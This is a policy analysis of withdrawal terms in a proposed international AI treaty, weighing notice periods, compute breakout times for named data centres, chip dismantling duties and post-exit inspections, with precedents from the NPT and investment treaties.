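For a treaty that includes the United States and China, twelve months' notice is a better default than four, with a shorter period for a member that faces a confirmed threat from outside. But the length matters less than what the departing state still owns when it leaves. The largest AI data centre of late 2026 would need about eleven days to perform a thousand times the computation that the MIRI draft's cap allows.

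### A test for enough warning

Let N be the notice period, B the breakout time after exit, and R the time the other members need to respond. A state that gives notice today and obeys the treaty until it leaves will have the forbidden system after N + B. The others have enough warning only if

N + B ≥ R

Suppose the remaining states need twelve months to respond and the departing state needs four months after its exit to break out. The notice period must then be at least eight months.

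The test is easy to misuse, because a state can do everything the treaty allows before it leaves. Suppose a project needs 12 months to build a data centre and 4 months to train the system. If the treaty restricts only training, the state can build during a 12-month notice period, which cuts B from 16 months to 4 and the total warning from 28 months to 16. If the state built the data centre before giving notice, a 4-month notice period would give the others only 8 months of warning. Drafters should therefore assume that the state has already finished all the lawful work, and count in B only the work the treaty forbids.

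If a state starts training on the day it gives notice, N no longer affects the test. The state finishes after B, so the others are safe only if B ≥ R. In the example, they are eight months short whether the treaty requires four months' notice or four years'. A notice period still makes the early training a breach and keeps inspectors in the country, but it does not make the training take longer.

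R depends on what the others want to do. If they want to negotiate, secure their computer networks or cut off chip sales, every month of notice helps. Notice helps much less if they want to train a forbidden system themselves, because the notice period binds them too. Suppose China gives notice and the United States does the same a month later. The United States will be free to train one month after China, whether the period is four months or twelve. Who finishes first depends on that one-month delay and on how fast each can train. The rule discussed earlier would remove the delay by letting the others leave on the same day as China.

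### How fast could existing chips pass the cap?

Analysts measure AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second during training, roughly half its 8-bit peak. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents therefore performs 10^20 operations per second. It reaches the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in just under three hours and 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days.

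The next table applies the same calculation to real data centres, using capacity estimates from the research group Epoch AI. The figure for Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which it updated in November 2026.

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest that the MIRI draft leaves outside monitored facilities | 16 | 2 years | About 2,000 years |
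| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 3.4 hours | 143 days |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | 130,000 | 2.1 hours | 89 days |
| Colossus 2, United States | 1.1 million | 15 minutes | 11 days |
| Meta Hyperion, United States (projected for January 2028) | 3.7 million | 5 minutes | 3 days |

These times assume that the whole site works on a single training run without interruption. In practice, developers lose time to hardware failures and use many of their chips for experiments. Even at half the assumed speed, Colossus 2 would reach 10^27 FLOP in about three weeks.

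A much smaller cluster could pass the cap within a notice period. Thirty-two H100s would take a year to pass it, and about 400 would take a month. At Horinger's estimated cost of $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100-equivalents, 400 would cost roughly $30 million.

The largest clusters are also growing quickly. Epoch AI found that the size of the largest single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued through a twelve-month notice period, the largest site would more than triple, and its time to reach 10^27 FLOP would fall by about 70 per cent. A treaty would probably slow this growth but would not stop it if members could keep adding chips to run existing AI services.

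### Why passing the cap is not the same as breakout

A model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP is not necessarily dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1, and the public can download both. They recommend a low cap because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because they think setting the cap too high would do enormous harm. 10^27 FLOP is about 250 times what DeepSeek-R1 took, and it isn't a known threshold for danger either.

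Computation is also only part of what makes a system capable. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then reward it for solving problems (reinforcement learning). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

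Good training data also matters a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested models trained with different combinations of recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the MIRI draft's cap, so the ratio may differ for large models. If it holds, a treaty that banned research on algorithms but ignored the collection of training data would let a state preparing to withdraw keep pursuing the larger source of progress.

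A departing state would also need electricity, cooling and researchers who knew how to run a large training project. After ten years under a treaty, it might have few such researchers left. But members could keep using the AI systems they already had, so a departing state could improve one of those with reinforcement learning. Breakout might then take less time than a full training run.

### Finke's case for four months

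Finke derives a four-month notice period from the emergency described earlier, in which a non-member acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap. Finke assumes the non-member is just starting to build the facilities, and wants members to have at least enough time to stay ahead of it. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre, the size Finke associates with a current frontier training run, was twelve months, but the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four. With four months' notice, a member that gives notice when construction starts is therefore free by the time the non-member's data centre opens, even if the non-member matches that record.

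This argument adds a second condition. Let O be the outsider's building time and D the delay before the members notice the construction. A member is free in time only if

D + N ≤ O

The earlier test sets a minimum for the notice period, N, and this one sets a maximum. With R at twelve months and B at four, N must be at least eight months. If the outsider takes twelve months to build and the members notice after one, N can be at most eleven months, so a nine-month period would satisfy both tests. If the outsider takes only four months, N can be at most three, and no single notice period satisfies both.

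A four-month notice period is short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements mentioned earlier. That alone is a weak reason to reject it, because probably few of those agreements dealt with anything a rival could build in four months.

More seriously, the argument does not fit a cap as low as the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP, because Finke assumes that a training run at the cap needs a large American data centre. An outsider could pass 10^24 FLOP in a month with 400 H100s, which would fit in an ordinary building and might need no construction. Finke does warn that building times could be shorter if the agreement restricted smaller data centres. With a cap this low, drafters should instead ask how long an outsider would need to build something the members could not safely ignore.

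Finke also counts only the time until the data centre opens, although the outsider would still have to train its system. Suppose it builds a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents in four months and then trains to 10^27 FLOP, finishing nearly eight months after construction began. If the members notice the construction after one month, the United States could wait out a notice period of about six months, train on Colossus 2 and still finish first. China, using Alibaba's Zhangbei site, could accept just under four months. By this rough calculation, Finke's figure is about right for China and shorter than it needs to be for the United States. The calculation covers only computation, with one data centre per country, and assumes that a departing member can keep its data centres, which the MIRI draft would not allow.

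Staying ahead of the outsider may not make anyone safer, though. If the danger is a system that nobody can control, a member that leaves to build one first adds a second source of danger. Finke expects members to press other countries to join, which would be a better response if it worked. A right to leave is a fallback in case that pressure fails.

### How quickly could an outsider build?

The four-month record is presumably Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis in 2024. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the investment firm BOND, gives the time as 122 days and quotes xAI as saying others had told it to expect 24 months. But xAI installed the chips in a former Electrolux factory, so it did not have to construct the building.

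Starting from empty land takes longer. Among the sites Epoch AI tracked, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, and the one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2. But part of a site can open much sooner. Colossus 2 had no computing capacity at the end of February 2025 and about 280,000 H100-equivalents by mid-October, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in about six weeks.

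Electricity is often the main source of delay. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor reports that the wait for a large grid connection has grown from 12–18 months in 2022 to four years or more, and that most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver a large transformer. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the finances of data centres in different countries and found that how soon a site gets power matters more than energy prices or taxes. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. Companies therefore have good reason to find ways around the queue, so building times may get shorter.

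An outsider would also need chips, and few countries could make their own. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, is short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. A country with a weaker chip industry than China's would probably have to buy chips from companies based in member states.

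The United Arab Emirates is a more realistic example than a country that builds everything itself. Finke assumes that the members are China and the NATO countries, which would leave the UAE outside the treaty. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank it with the United States as one of the two most competitive places to build, largely because projects there move fast. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the UAE's Stargate site, which is for OpenAI's use, would reach 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028. Epoch AI's record of the site begins in June 2025, so even the first stage would take about eighteen months. The members would have seen the site being built and could have withheld the chips.

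An outsider could match the four-month record only if it already had a building, a power supply and a large stock of chips. A year or more seems much more likely.

### The case for twelve months or more

The main argument for long notice is that it gives other members time to respond when a state leaves because it expects to win the race. These rivals may have few large data centres, and the fastest plans for a gigawatt site take about a year. With twelve months' notice, they could have one ready at about the time the state leaves. They would also have time to try to change its mind, although the record of earlier notice periods suggests that they would rarely succeed. Scher and colleagues would also use the notice period to make sure that the departing state's chips are out of use.

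Finke fears that members will be trapped in the treaty while an outsider advances, but a long notice period also protects them from being surprised by another member. The next table compares the two periods, assuming training takes four months.

| What happens | With 4 months' notice | With 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider builds a data centre in 4 months | A member that gives notice at the start is free when it opens | The member is free 8 months too late |
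| An outsider builds one in 12 months | The member is free 8 months early | The member is free when it opens |
| A member leaves with a large data centre and starts training | The others have 8 months' warning | They have 16 months |
| A member leaves without one, builds for 12 months and then trains | They have 20 months | They have 28 months |
| A member starts training on the day it gives notice | They have 4 months | They have 4 months |

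The United States might want a short notice period for itself, in case an outsider catches up, and a long one for China. It cannot have both unless the treaty distinguishes between the two situations.

A treaty that included both the United States and China would cover the countries best able to break out, so its members should worry more about each other than about outsiders. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Any outsider would start far behind, which favours a notice period of twelve months over one of four.

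A notice period of two or three years would not necessarily be better than a shorter one. A government that believed an outsider would succeed within six months would not wait two years to respond. It would probably cheat or claim a right to suspend its duties, and the other members might then get no warning. Long notice also encourages governments to announce their departure too early. If the notice period is twelve months and an outsider can build in four, a member that wants to be free by the time the outsider finishes has to give notice eight months before construction begins, perhaps because of a rumour about a chip purchase. It could revoke the notice later, but its rivals might already have reacted.

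### Could a treaty have two notice periods?

The treaty could deal with both fears by requiring twelve months' notice normally and four months if its technical body confirms an outside threat, such as a non-member building a site for at least 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Whether this worked would depend on when the four months began. If they began only after the finding, a member that needed one month to notice the construction and two more to get it confirmed would be free to leave seven months after construction started. An outsider that matched the record would have opened its data centre three months before that. It would be better to start the clock when the member gave notice, and to let a later finding cut the period from twelve months to four. The member could then leave after five months, while the outsider was still training.

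A technical body could probably confirm many such threats without entering the country. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need enormous chillers. Epoch AI uses satellite images to see when builders clear land and put roofs on, and counts the cooling units to estimate a site's power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its database covered an estimated 44 per cent of global AI computing capacity by September 2026, across 86 sites. That leaves out more than half, but Epoch AI relies mostly on satellite images and public records, and a government agency with access to intelligence should do better.

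Some threats would still be hard to confirm. A converted factory like the one in Memphis shows no land clearing and already has a roof. Epoch AI warns that cooling capacity can be twice or half what its model estimates, although the estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases it could check exactly. Satellite images cannot show whether a site is training a new system or running an old one, so the treaty would have to judge sites by their capacity, and some ordinary commercial data centres would count as threats.

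As with an escalator clause, a member might help create the threat, so the treaty should exclude any site that the departing state's companies own, supply or use.

A confirmed outside threat also does not prove that a member is leaving because of it. China might take advantage of the discovery of a real data centre elsewhere to leave and race the United States, which would then have eight months' warning instead of sixteen. The United States could also leave on the shorter notice, so it would not be stuck in the treaty, but both countries would be out sooner. Raising the cap for everyone, as described earlier, would often be a safer response to a moderate outside threat.

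A treaty could instead set different notice periods for different duties. A departing state might be free of the compute cap after four months but still have to admit inspectors and report its chips for twelve. It could then respond quickly to a state outside the treaty, and its rivals could see what it was training. They would still have less time before it finished than if the cap also lasted twelve months, so this protects better against misunderstanding than against a state determined to race.

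The notice period could also depend on a country's computing capacity. If B is several years for a country with no large data centre, the others do not need much notice from it. Countries with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents might give three months' notice, and countries with more than 100,000 might give twelve. Small countries would find such a treaty easier to join, while the United States and China would both be in the top group and face the same rule. The treaty should use each country's peak capacity over, say, the previous two years, so that a country could not shorten its notice period by moving chips abroad just before giving notice.

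### Does faster AI progress call for longer notice?

When training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same level of ability, so B shrinks. The newest data suggest that methods may be improving much faster than before, but the data are hard to interpret.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of its models' pretraining loss, which shows how well they predict unseen text after pretraining (lower is better). Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. At the new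 rate, OpenAI makes a year of the earlier progress in about seven weeks.

This does not mean that breakout has become seven times faster, because the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The earlier rate therefore understates how fast AI was improving, and the comparison makes the change look larger than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

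Broader measures show a smaller acceleration or none. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two other capability indices do not show the break in trend seen in OpenAI's data. METR researchers think this discrepancy may arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

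In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers one explanation for the sudden improvement, arguing that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. A treaty could create a similar backlog. If researchers kept having ideas they could not test at scale, a departing state could try them all as soon as it left, and B would be shorter after ten years under the treaty than after one. The MIRI draft's restrictions on research would reduce the backlog, but inspectors cannot easily tell what people have thought of.

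Drafters do not need to predict this precisely. For a state that leaves with a large data centre, B is already only perhaps four months, so even instant training would shorten the others' warning by only four months. The cautious choice is to assume that B is zero and set N equal to R. If the others need a year to respond, the notice period should be a year, and any time the departing state spends on training gives them extra time to respond.

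### Which input matters most?

The right notice period depends most on B, and above all on whether the departing state still has a large working data centre on the day it leaves. Lengthening the notice period from four months to twelve adds eight months of warning. Making the state build a new gigawatt site first adds at least a year, or 3.6 years at the slowest pace Epoch AI recorded. Without its data centres, a state that gave four months' notice would still need about twenty months to complete a breakout. R matters just as much in the formula, but governments can only guess at it until they have decided how they would respond.

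Hidden chips could undo this advantage. A secret cluster of about 32,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^27 FLOP within a twelve-month notice period while inspectors watched the declared sites. Such a cluster would have less than half the capacity of Horinger and about 3 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. If a country had declared a million H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to account for about 97 per cent of all its chips before its rivals could safely rely on the full notice period.

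## What could a departing state be required to do before and after it leaves?

A notice period protects the other members much better if the departing state has no large data centre on the day it leaves. The MIRI draft would therefore make a state give up its AI chips and chip-making equipment before leaving. No earlier treaty seems to contain such a duty, and a state that wanted to race would probably ignore it. Milder duties, above all continued inspection, have some precedent and could let the other members see early whether they have reason to worry.

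### Article XV of the MIRI draft

The first two of Article XV's four paragraphs set out familiar terms: unlimited duration, a supreme-interests clause and twelve months' notice.

Paragraph 3 requires the state, during the twelve months, to help the treaty's technical body and the members of the Executive Council certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. The state must either move every chip cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s out of its territory to a custodian the Council approves, or make it permanently inoperable. It must do the same with other assets that could help someone build superintelligence, such as equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures "go beyond what we readily find" in past withdrawal clauses.

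The draft defines advanced chips as those made with a 28-nanometre process or a finer one, which includes the processors in modern smartphones. Read literally, the duty would mean that a departing state would lose factories that have little to do with AI. The state would also have to be unable to deploy any system above the treaty's training thresholds. This is stricter than the limit on remaining members, which could keep running older models that exceed those thresholds.

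Under paragraph 4, a state that has left can still face what the draft calls Protective Actions. Members may take these against anyone, inside or outside the treaty, if they have credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, they may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. They must publicly explain what they are targeting and what would make them stop. Article XV, which MIRI's summary calls "a process for orderly withdrawal", depends heavily on this threat. Paragraph 3 has departing states acknowledge that their cooperation helps the others avoid taking Protective Actions.

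The article contains no schedule, so a state could promise to cooperate yet keep all its chips running until the last month. Partial dismantling would not help much, because by the earlier breakout calculation, a state that had disabled 900,000 of its 1 million H100-equivalents could still reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months.

The duty to cooperate also ends with the notice period. Scher and colleagues write that departing states "forgo the right to AI infrastructure", but Article XV does not forbid a former member from buying or making new chips. A former member that trained a model above the cap would count as aiming at superintelligence under the draft's definitions. If it only rebuilt its data centres, the remaining members might have to argue about its intentions.

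A more serious problem concerns the United States and China, as members of the Executive Council. The Council acts by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. A member that gave notice would apparently keep its veto for the next twelve months. It could reject every proposed custodian for its chips and block a finding that it had failed to cooperate. Drafters should take away a departing state's vote on decisions about its exit.

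The legal basis for paragraph 4 is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the sanctions on North Korea after it left the NPT, but the Security Council imposed those under the UN Charter. The Charter prevails over other treaties, and it allows force only in self-defence or with the Council's authorization. The draft invokes self-defence, but many lawyers would doubt that a training run counts as an armed attack. Members would have a much stronger legal case if they limited themselves to trade restrictions.

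### Duties that have outlasted membership

Investment treaties often contain a survival clause, which keeps some duties in force after a state leaves. Huikuri and Shim note that the Energy Charter Treaty, an agreement on energy trade and investment, requires a state to protect existing investments for twenty years after it withdraws.

Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty on 1 January 2016. The next year Rockhopper, a British company that had invested in an Italian offshore oilfield in 2014, brought a claim against it. According to Ciarb's *Case note*, the treaty's survival clause protects that investment until 2036. The Climate Litigation Database's *Rockhopper v. Italy* records that in August 2022 a tribunal ordered Italy to pay €190 million plus interest for refusing to let the company produce oil. A review committee annulled the award in June 2025 because one of the arbitrators had not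 disclosed an old criminal conviction, which a court had long since quashed. Rockhopper then began a new case, according to IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026). Ten years after Italy left, the survival clause still exposed it to claims but had not produced a lasting award for Rockhopper.

Claimants can also pursue a state that refuses to pay. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to former majority shareholders of the oil company Yukos for expropriating it. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that an English judge rejected Russia's objections to enforcement and held that Britain must recognize the award, which allows the shareholders to seek to seize Russian assets there. The case is only indirect evidence about survival clauses, because Russia had applied the Energy Charter Treaty provisionally without ratifying it and broke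 up Yukos before ending that arrangement in 2009.

These cases suit claimants who want money from a state that owns property abroad. A court in London can seize a building Russia owns there, but it cannot stop an AI training run in Siberia. Investment treaties also give private companies a right to sue and a strong reason to use it. Under an AI treaty, other governments would have to bring the claim, and they might decide not to in order to avoid a conflict.

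Nuclear inspections are closer to what an AI treaty needs. Most of the IAEA's inspection agreements depend on membership of the NPT, so they lapse when a state leaves. Ford wants states to arrange in advance for an older type of agreement, which does not depend on membership, to take over if they withdraw. Goldschmidt's proposed resolution would similarly have made inspections of sensitive facilities irreversible.

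Other proposals concern equipment that a state imported while it was a member. In the 2005 speech that Cirincione reproduces, the United States argued that suppliers should reserve the right to demand the return or elimination of whatever they had sold, and that a notice of withdrawal should be enough reason to suspend supplies. The IAEA already has a limited power of this kind. Under its statute, it can take back material and equipment supplied for one of its own projects if the recipient violates its inspection agreement and does not correct the problem in a reasonable time. Ford would make a return clause a condition of nuclear trade, and would treat a buyer's refusal to accept one as a sign that it might want weapons.

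Governments have done very little with these ideas. Writing eighteen years after North Korea left the NPT, Ford found only one step in this direction, the non-binding appeal to suppliers in Resolution 1887. The resolution also urged suppliers to insist on permanent inspections. Tribunals have held unwilling governments to their investment promises, but nobody has forced a state that left the NPT to accept continued inspections or return equipment.

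### What would these duties look like for AI?

An AI treaty could use any of these precedents, alone or with the MIRI draft's dismantling duty. The precedents differ a good deal in what inspectors could check.

| Duty | What inspectors could verify | What would remain out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or destroying large chip clusters | Serial numbers, compared with the state's register | Hidden chips; the staff's experience |
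| Continued inspection after exit | What declared chips are doing | Hidden clusters; research that needs few chips |
| Freeze on new chips and construction during notice | Deliveries and large building works | Sites and stockpiles completed before the notice |
| Return of imported chips | Which chips came back | Chips made at home; models already trained |
| Custody of model weights | That the stored copy is genuine and known servers no longer hold another | Secret copies; models the public can download |

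Inspecting a state after it leaves needs little new technology, since the MIRI draft already provides for on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work. The difficulty is that inspectors would lose their legal right of entry on the exit date. An AI treaty could follow older nuclear agreements by attaching the inspection right to each chip instead of to membership. Buyers would accept inspection of a chip for as long as it worked. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so continuing inspections for about five years after withdrawal might be enough for a country that imported all its chips. For the United States and China, inspections would have to cover chip factories too, because they could otherwise replace inspected chips with new ones.

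Inspectors with full access to declared sites could still miss a secret one. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

A freeze during the notice period would require only a small change to the draft. The technical body must already approve every transfer of AI chips, with 14 days' warning, but sales between members are presumed approved. Drafters could reverse that presumption for any state that has given notice, as the United States suggested for nuclear supplies in 2005. A state that planned ahead would stock up before giving notice. The draft deals with this by letting the Executive Council limit the world's annual chip production. The Council must also approve each sale of chip-making equipment, based partly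 on how likely the buyer is to withdraw. Because these controls apply from the start, they would probably do more to limit breakout than a freeze that began only at notice.

Return clauses could work better for AI chips than they have for nuclear equipment. Nuclear suppliers compete, and Ford complains that only the United States and Japan insist that buyers accept the IAEA's stricter inspections. The chip trade has fewer suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines they require. If their governments agreed on a return clause, most buyers would have to sign it. The clause would do much less to restrain China, which is developing its own supply chain, or the United States, whose companies design most AI chips.

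Giving up the chips would also be expensive. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a country with a million H100s would lose roughly $31 billion worth of chips, many of them private property. Article XV does not mention compensation. The remaining members could offer to buy the chips at a fair price. That would make the duty easier to accept for a state leaving for reasons other than racing, but $31 billion would hardly matter to a government that expected to build superintelligence.

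Custody of model weights is the weakest of these duties. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A departing state could hand over its weights and delete the rest in front of inspectors, but the inspectors could never prove that no other copy existed, because even a very large model fits on a few hard drives. Custody would be most useful for powerful, unpublished models that predate the treaty. The MIRI draft bars members from giving such models more than 10^23 FLOP of further training, and a state that kept one after leaving could ignore that limit. Article XV does not specify whether weights are among the assets a state must surrender, and drafters should settle this.

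A treaty cannot erase what AI researchers know. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and they quote one laboratory head who would trust fewer than 150 people to lead the development of a frontier model. In a follow-up post, MIRI worries that even a few of these researchers could give a country outside the treaty a disproportionate advantage, and proposes paying former AI developers to do safer work. A treaty could also require a departing state to let its researchers emigrate, which some might want to do if they thought their government was about to act recklessly.

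### Would a state that wants to race comply?

Requiring a departing state to hand over its chips would probably achieve little, because a state that wants to race will keep them and most states willing to give them up have little reason to leave. A few states might comply and still want to leave, such as a small country that finds the inspections too costly or one whose new government dislikes the treaty's limits on research, but their departures would worry the other members least.

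Article XV also conflicts with the usual reason for a supreme-interests clause. Suppose a country outside the treaty is close to building a forbidden system. A member could lawfully leave, but it would first have to give up the chips it needed to respond. After twelve months it would be weaker than if it had stayed. Governments would notice this before signing, so the exit right would be worth little to them as insurance.

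Scher and colleagues would probably accept that result, because they think superintelligence would endanger everyone, including the country that built it, and they want barriers to withdrawal. A government that fully agreed with them would lose nothing by promising never to race, but one that was only half convinced would be promising to disarm at the moment it felt most threatened.

In an online discussion of the draft, one reader called the withdrawal terms "undercooked" and doubted that a superpower would accept them. Scher replied that he lacked expertise in this area and did not have much confidence in the terms, which he expected governments to negotiate at length. He thought incentives outside the text mattered more. If world leaders were seriously worried about superintelligence, he argued, leaving would not look very attractive regardless of the terms in Article XV. Members would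 get chips to run existing AI models, while a country outside the agreement would get none or would risk having the members disrupt its AI work.

A chip embargo is a good response to the departure of a country that imports its chips. MIRI notes that chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country without fresh supplies would slowly lose its computing capacity. An embargo is a much weaker response to the departure of either of the two leading powers. If the United States left, China would have to organize an embargo against the country whose companies design most of the world's AI chips. MIRI says that departing states pose an "outsized risk", because it expects the members to hold most of the world's AI hardware.

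Finke is more pessimistic about enforcement and assumes that no member can switch off another's chips. A state would then comply mainly to protect its reputation, and that concern would hardly persuade a government to dismantle its best data centres.

A treaty could back these duties with stronger measures. Scher and colleagues mention killswitches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, and data centres in third countries that could confiscate them if the owner withdrew. Chip licences could also lapse on exit, or sanctions could apply automatically. The draft requires none of these measures, although it allows the technical body to adopt remote deactivation as a way of verifying how members use their chips.

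### What could the other members learn from a refusal?

A duty that a racing state would refuse to perform can still be useful, because the refusal is a warning. Suppose, with invented figures, that the other members see a 30 per cent chance that a state giving notice plans to race, and the treaty requires that state to meet a first deadline within three months. If 80 per cent of harmless states would comply but only 10 per cent of racing ones would, a missed deadline raises the members' estimate to about 66 per cent, while compliance lowers it to about 5 per cent. They would know this nine months before the exit.

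The result depends on harmless states' willingness to comply. If the duty were so harsh that only 20 per cent of them would comply, a missed deadline would raise the estimate from 30 per cent to just 33. Full dismantling could easily be that harsh, since many governments would resent destroying their data centres even if they had no plan to race. Partial dismantling risks being too lenient, because a state with plenty of chips could disable a quarter of them to look harmless and race with the rest.

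Continued inspection is a better test of whether a departing state is honest. It puts little burden on an honest state, but a state that is training a forbidden system can hardly allow it. A treaty could therefore require full access for inspectors and a freeze on new chips from the first day of notice, and leave the removal of chips until later. If a state shut out inspectors in the first week, its rivals would have almost the whole year of notice to prepare.

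A clear deadline would also put a departing state in breach if it refused an inspection required by the exit clause. Lawful notice alone does not free the other members from their own limits, but if the breach was serious enough, the members most affected would have a right to suspend the treaty in their relations with that state.

The right to drop the compute cap could itself start a race. If poor record-keeping left inspectors unable to find 2 per cent of a country's chips, for example, a rival could use the discrepancy as an excuse to drop its own limits. The treaty should therefore set out a sequence of responses, with extra inspections first, then a halt in chip sales, then sanctions. Members should be free of the cap only if the technical body finds evidence of prohibited training, and the departing state should not be able to veto that finding.

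A survival clause would extend these legal grounds beyond the exit date. If a state had promised on joining to keep its chips open to inspection for five years after leaving, it could not easily complain that the other members were inventing rules for a non-member. Smaller countries might then find it easier to join in sanctions.

These requirements achieve little if governments do not act on the warning, as the Security Council failed to do when North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors.
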